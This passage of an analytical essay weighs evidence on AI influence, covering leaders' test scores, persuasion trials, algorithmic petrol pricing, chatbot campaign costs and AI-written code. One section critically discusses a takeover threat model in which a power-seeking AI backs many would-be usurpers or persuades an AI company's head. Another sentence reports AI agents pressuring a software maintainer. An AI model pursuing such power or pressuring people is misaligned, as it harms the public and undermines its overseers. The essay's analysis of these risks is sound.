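| Occupation | Cognitive score | Earnings, thousands of kronor |
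|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

A score of +0.85 is higher than about 80% of men's scores, and +1.2 is higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, with scores around +3. Instead, leaders score lower than doctors, although they earn more.

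That expectation is too demanding. Suppose the heads of large companies are the best 0.1% of men at leading, and leadership skill has a correlation of only 0.25 with the test. Their average score would be about +0.84, almost exactly the figure in the table. They would average above +3 only if leadership depended on almost nothing except what the test measures. Even with a correlation of 0.25, someone with a score of +3 would be expected to lead better than about 77% of people, so the skill the test measures would still be useful.

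Doctors could also score higher than executives because of how they are selected, even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs. Medical schools choose applicants largely by their grades, which depend on similar abilities to the army test, while company boards and voters look for other things as well. Comparing executives with one another avoids much of this problem, and their scores rise with company size. This may mean that intelligence helps more in larger companies, or just that large companies prefer candidates with good degrees.

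A second possible explanation for the table, which matters for the question of separate domains, is that leaders owe their positions to skills the test didn't measure, such as reading people and building alliances. In that case, the test measures the wrong skill, and the scores aren't evidence that skill stops helping in a chaotic world. An AI system that was very good at building alliances could still have a large advantage. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show what would happen far above the human range, because the data include nobody at that level.

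### Whether people are already near the limit

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have always gained it through tools. Like Barak and Edelman, they compare AI with people who use AI. They think that machines far outperform people mainly where speed is decisive, as in chess, and that few real tasks are like this.

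They argue that in many other tasks, some error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and trained people already perform close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, claims that events are already proving both predictions wrong. For forecasting, it cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. According to these figures, language models have passed the median member of the public and are about 20% behind superforecasters, and would catch up by mid-2027 if progress continued in a straight line.

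This doesn't falsify Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows AI to catch up with people but not to pull far ahead. A straight-line projection can't show whether AI will pull far ahead, because it assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. If the remaining error is mostly unavoidable, AI performance will level off near that of the best human teams. A clear lead over those teams across several hundred new questions would be much better evidence against the prediction.

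On persuasion, the reply cites GPT-4's success in online debates, several suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The debate participants had nothing at stake, so the debates don't test the prediction. The other cases involve terrible harm, but without a comparison to human manipulators, they don't show that AI is better at manipulation.

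The 2026 trials do include that comparison. Among people who had opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But changing an opinion in a survey is different from acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier test in which people could lose a £20 bonus by giving it to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The £1 bonus in the 2026 donation trial is open to the same criticism.

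The results are more damaging to the reasoning behind the prediction. AI beat debating champions by more than 4 points, which it could not have done if they had been close to the limit of persuasion. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Persuasion in text therefore seems to depend a good deal on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect machines to win at that kind of task.

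A fair test of their actual prediction would need a real cost to the person being persuaded. Researchers could let participants earn £50, then have AI and professional salespeople try to sell them an overpriced product. Participants would know they could keep the money, and the researchers would refund anyone who bought the product afterwards.

### When a slight advantage could be enough

The arguments so far concern how much better than people AI might become, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small lead might be enough for an AI system that wanted power. It points out that Lenin and Napoleon took over countries with ordinary human abilities. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who made progress.

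If 50 people each make an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. However, attempts to gain power are rarely independent. If one of the 50 tells a journalist, the other 49 become harder to help. The author's opponent in the debate makes a similar point, that people, unlike a computer with a security flaw, notice strange events and push back.

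The historical examples also show only that such a rise is possible. The essay concedes that most people with similar ambitions fail, and history books contain little about them. An AI system with slightly more skill than Lenin would still need an opportunity like the one the First World War gave him.

A second version of the reply concerns a few decision-makers. The essay argues that an AI system could start with the head of an AI company, who is likely to expect good things from AI and to feel attached to a system the company built. Controlling such a company would give the system access to almost a billion chatbot users and much of the world's software. This version requires the system to reach very few people, but it must persuade one particular person, which none of the persuasion trials tested.

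The reply is more convincing about scale. A company whose chatbot already talks to hundreds of millions of people has an audience, and even a small average effect could matter in a close election. The chatbot wouldn't need to be better than a human canvasser, because it could reach people no canvasser visits. But this advantage comes from access, and it would belong first to the company that runs the chatbot.

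### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The clearest field evidence of AI influence comes from a market and doesn't involve argument. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing, such as a jump in how often it changed its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method was detecting adoption of the software.

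The researchers also had to deal with the possibility that stations adopted the software for reasons connected with their profits. For example, if a new housing estate opens next to a station, the owner may buy pricing software because they expect more customers. The station's margin (the gap between its price and its costs) could then rise even if the software had no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand, which makes a station more likely to adopt the software but isn't a response to one housing estate.

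Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby, according to the paper's 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, conclude that the software may have weakened competition.

The comparison with isolated stations suggests that the gains came from weaker competition. If the software had simply been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The result for pairs supports the same explanation, since one station can't keep prices high if its neighbour keeps undercutting it.

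The software could have had this effect without understanding its rivals, because reacting quickly can be enough. In the earlier example of two bicycle shops, each earned 2,000 coins a day at a price of 100. Suppose the shops are open for ten hours a day, and one cuts its price to 99, but its rival's software matches the cut after 15 minutes. The first shop gets all the customers for those 15 minutes, then splits them at the lower price for the rest of the day. It earns about 1,999 coins, slightly less than if it had kept its price at 100, so neither shop has a reason to cut its price.

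The researchers saw the prices but not the algorithms, so they can't tell whether the stations' programs worked like this. The study does show that delegating pricing to software can change what many people pay, without the software using any of the skills in the persuasion trials. Drivers had to buy petrol from somebody, and the station owners had already let the software set the price.

### Suppliers, voters and programmers

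Some companies also let software negotiate. Walmart, for example, has used a chatbot from the company Pactum to agree terms with suppliers. A buyer can set limits for the program in advance, so a poor deal costs little, and the supplier has a reason to answer because it wants the business. These conditions make supplier contracts much easier to automate than coalition talks. A high rate of agreement wouldn't prove much about the chatbot's bargaining skill, though, since a supplier may accept whatever a very large customer offers.

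Political campaigns have AI that can persuade, but they lack an audience for it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. These reports show that people are trying this, but not that it changes votes. One campaign's chatbot got hardly any replies in the 2026 US midterm elections.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot. In experiments, Claude was about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were paying attention, with an effect of around 5 percentage points on support for one immigration policy a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and compared the cost with that of video advertisements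 on YouTube and of paid participants from Prolific, a survey site.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed effect, in points | Cost per person persuaded | Estimated number within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not estimated |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
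| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |

The figure of 57,000 assumes that the advertisement reaches 130 million American adults. When 8,253 people saw it, only 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

The chatbot looks cheaper than video mainly because of the effects that Chen and colleagues assumed. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With 14%, the cost per person persuaded by video falls from $100 to about $7, far below every chatbot figure. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The table is therefore better evidence that finding willing listeners is expensive than that AI persuades people more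 cheaply.

The result could change even if the models don't improve. Someone who already asks a chatbot about politics doesn't need to see an advertisement or be paid a dollar to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. For the companies that run them, other uses have already covered almost the entire cost of reaching people.

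Programming is a useful comparison because AI has spread through it very quickly. *AI is not normal technology* reports that AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Both figures describe a company that sells the tool, and the share of code doesn't measure its value. But even a much lower share at other companies would far exceed anything on record for AI in politics.

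Barak and Edelman's prediction fits AI-written code better than anything else in the record. A programmer asks for the code, tests can catch many mistakes within minutes, and the programmer can undo a bad change. Most of this code isn't influence in the sense used here, since a program that adds up invoices, for example, doesn't change anyone's mind. Code becomes influence when it determines, for example, which job applications a manager sees first.

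There is much less evidence of AI systems seeking influence on their own initiative. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

### Why the order doesn't follow skill

Influence depends on more than capability, which is what a system can do under good conditions. The system also needs access to the relevant people or decisions, at a cost somebody will pay. People who rely on it have to trust its results, and somebody with authority has to permit its use. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation on the same project as the essay, makes a related distinction between a new capability, the products companies build with it, early adoption, and the slower changes people make to take advantage of it.

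The table applies these conditions to the uses discussed in this section.

| Use | Skill needed | Access | Permission | When mistakes show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing petrol | Little | Drivers need fuel anyway | From the station's owner | Within days, in sales figures |
| Writing code | High | The programmer asks for it | From the employer | Often within minutes, in tests |
| Agreeing terms with suppliers | Moderate | Suppliers want the business | From the buyer, within set limits | At signing for price, later for quality |
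| Persuading voters by text | High | Most voters don't reply | From the campaign, and from each voter | Seldom clearly, even after the election |
| Leading a company or party | Unknown | Members, rivals and partners all matter | From a board or an electorate | After years |

Skill alone could explain why AI influenced petrol pricing first, but not why political persuasion has lagged behind programming, since AI reached a very high level at both within about a year of each other. Access and trust explain this lag better. Programmers invite AI into their work and can check what it does, while voters mostly ignore it and campaigns can't easily tell whether it is working.

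The main difference between agreeing terms with a supplier and leading a coalition is whether people will let an AI do it. A company can let a chatbot negotiate a small contract because the worst outcome is a slightly bad price. A party leader who let one negotiate a coalition could lose the government. She might refuse even if the chatbot were a better negotiator than her, because her partners want a promise from someone they can hold responsible.

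Capability still limits where AI has influence. No campaign in 2017 could have used AI to hold a persuasive conversation, whatever access it had. Nobody knows how well AI would lead a party, because the available tests are too short, so the absence of recorded cases could reflect a lack of skill as well as a lack of permission. The explanation is also tentative because it rests on only a handful of cases.

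A new way of getting people into conversation could increase political influence far more than a more persuasive model could. At the midterm campaign's reply rate of 1.7%, getting everyone to reply could multiply the average shift among targeted voters by almost 59. Better arguments could multiply it by less than 8, since the effect in the trials was already 12.9 points and nobody can move by more than 100.

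Chatbots that people already use every day offer such a way. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that run them could gain leverage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations. In either case, users start the conversation, which would give the companies a power that the campaign in the midterm elections lacked.
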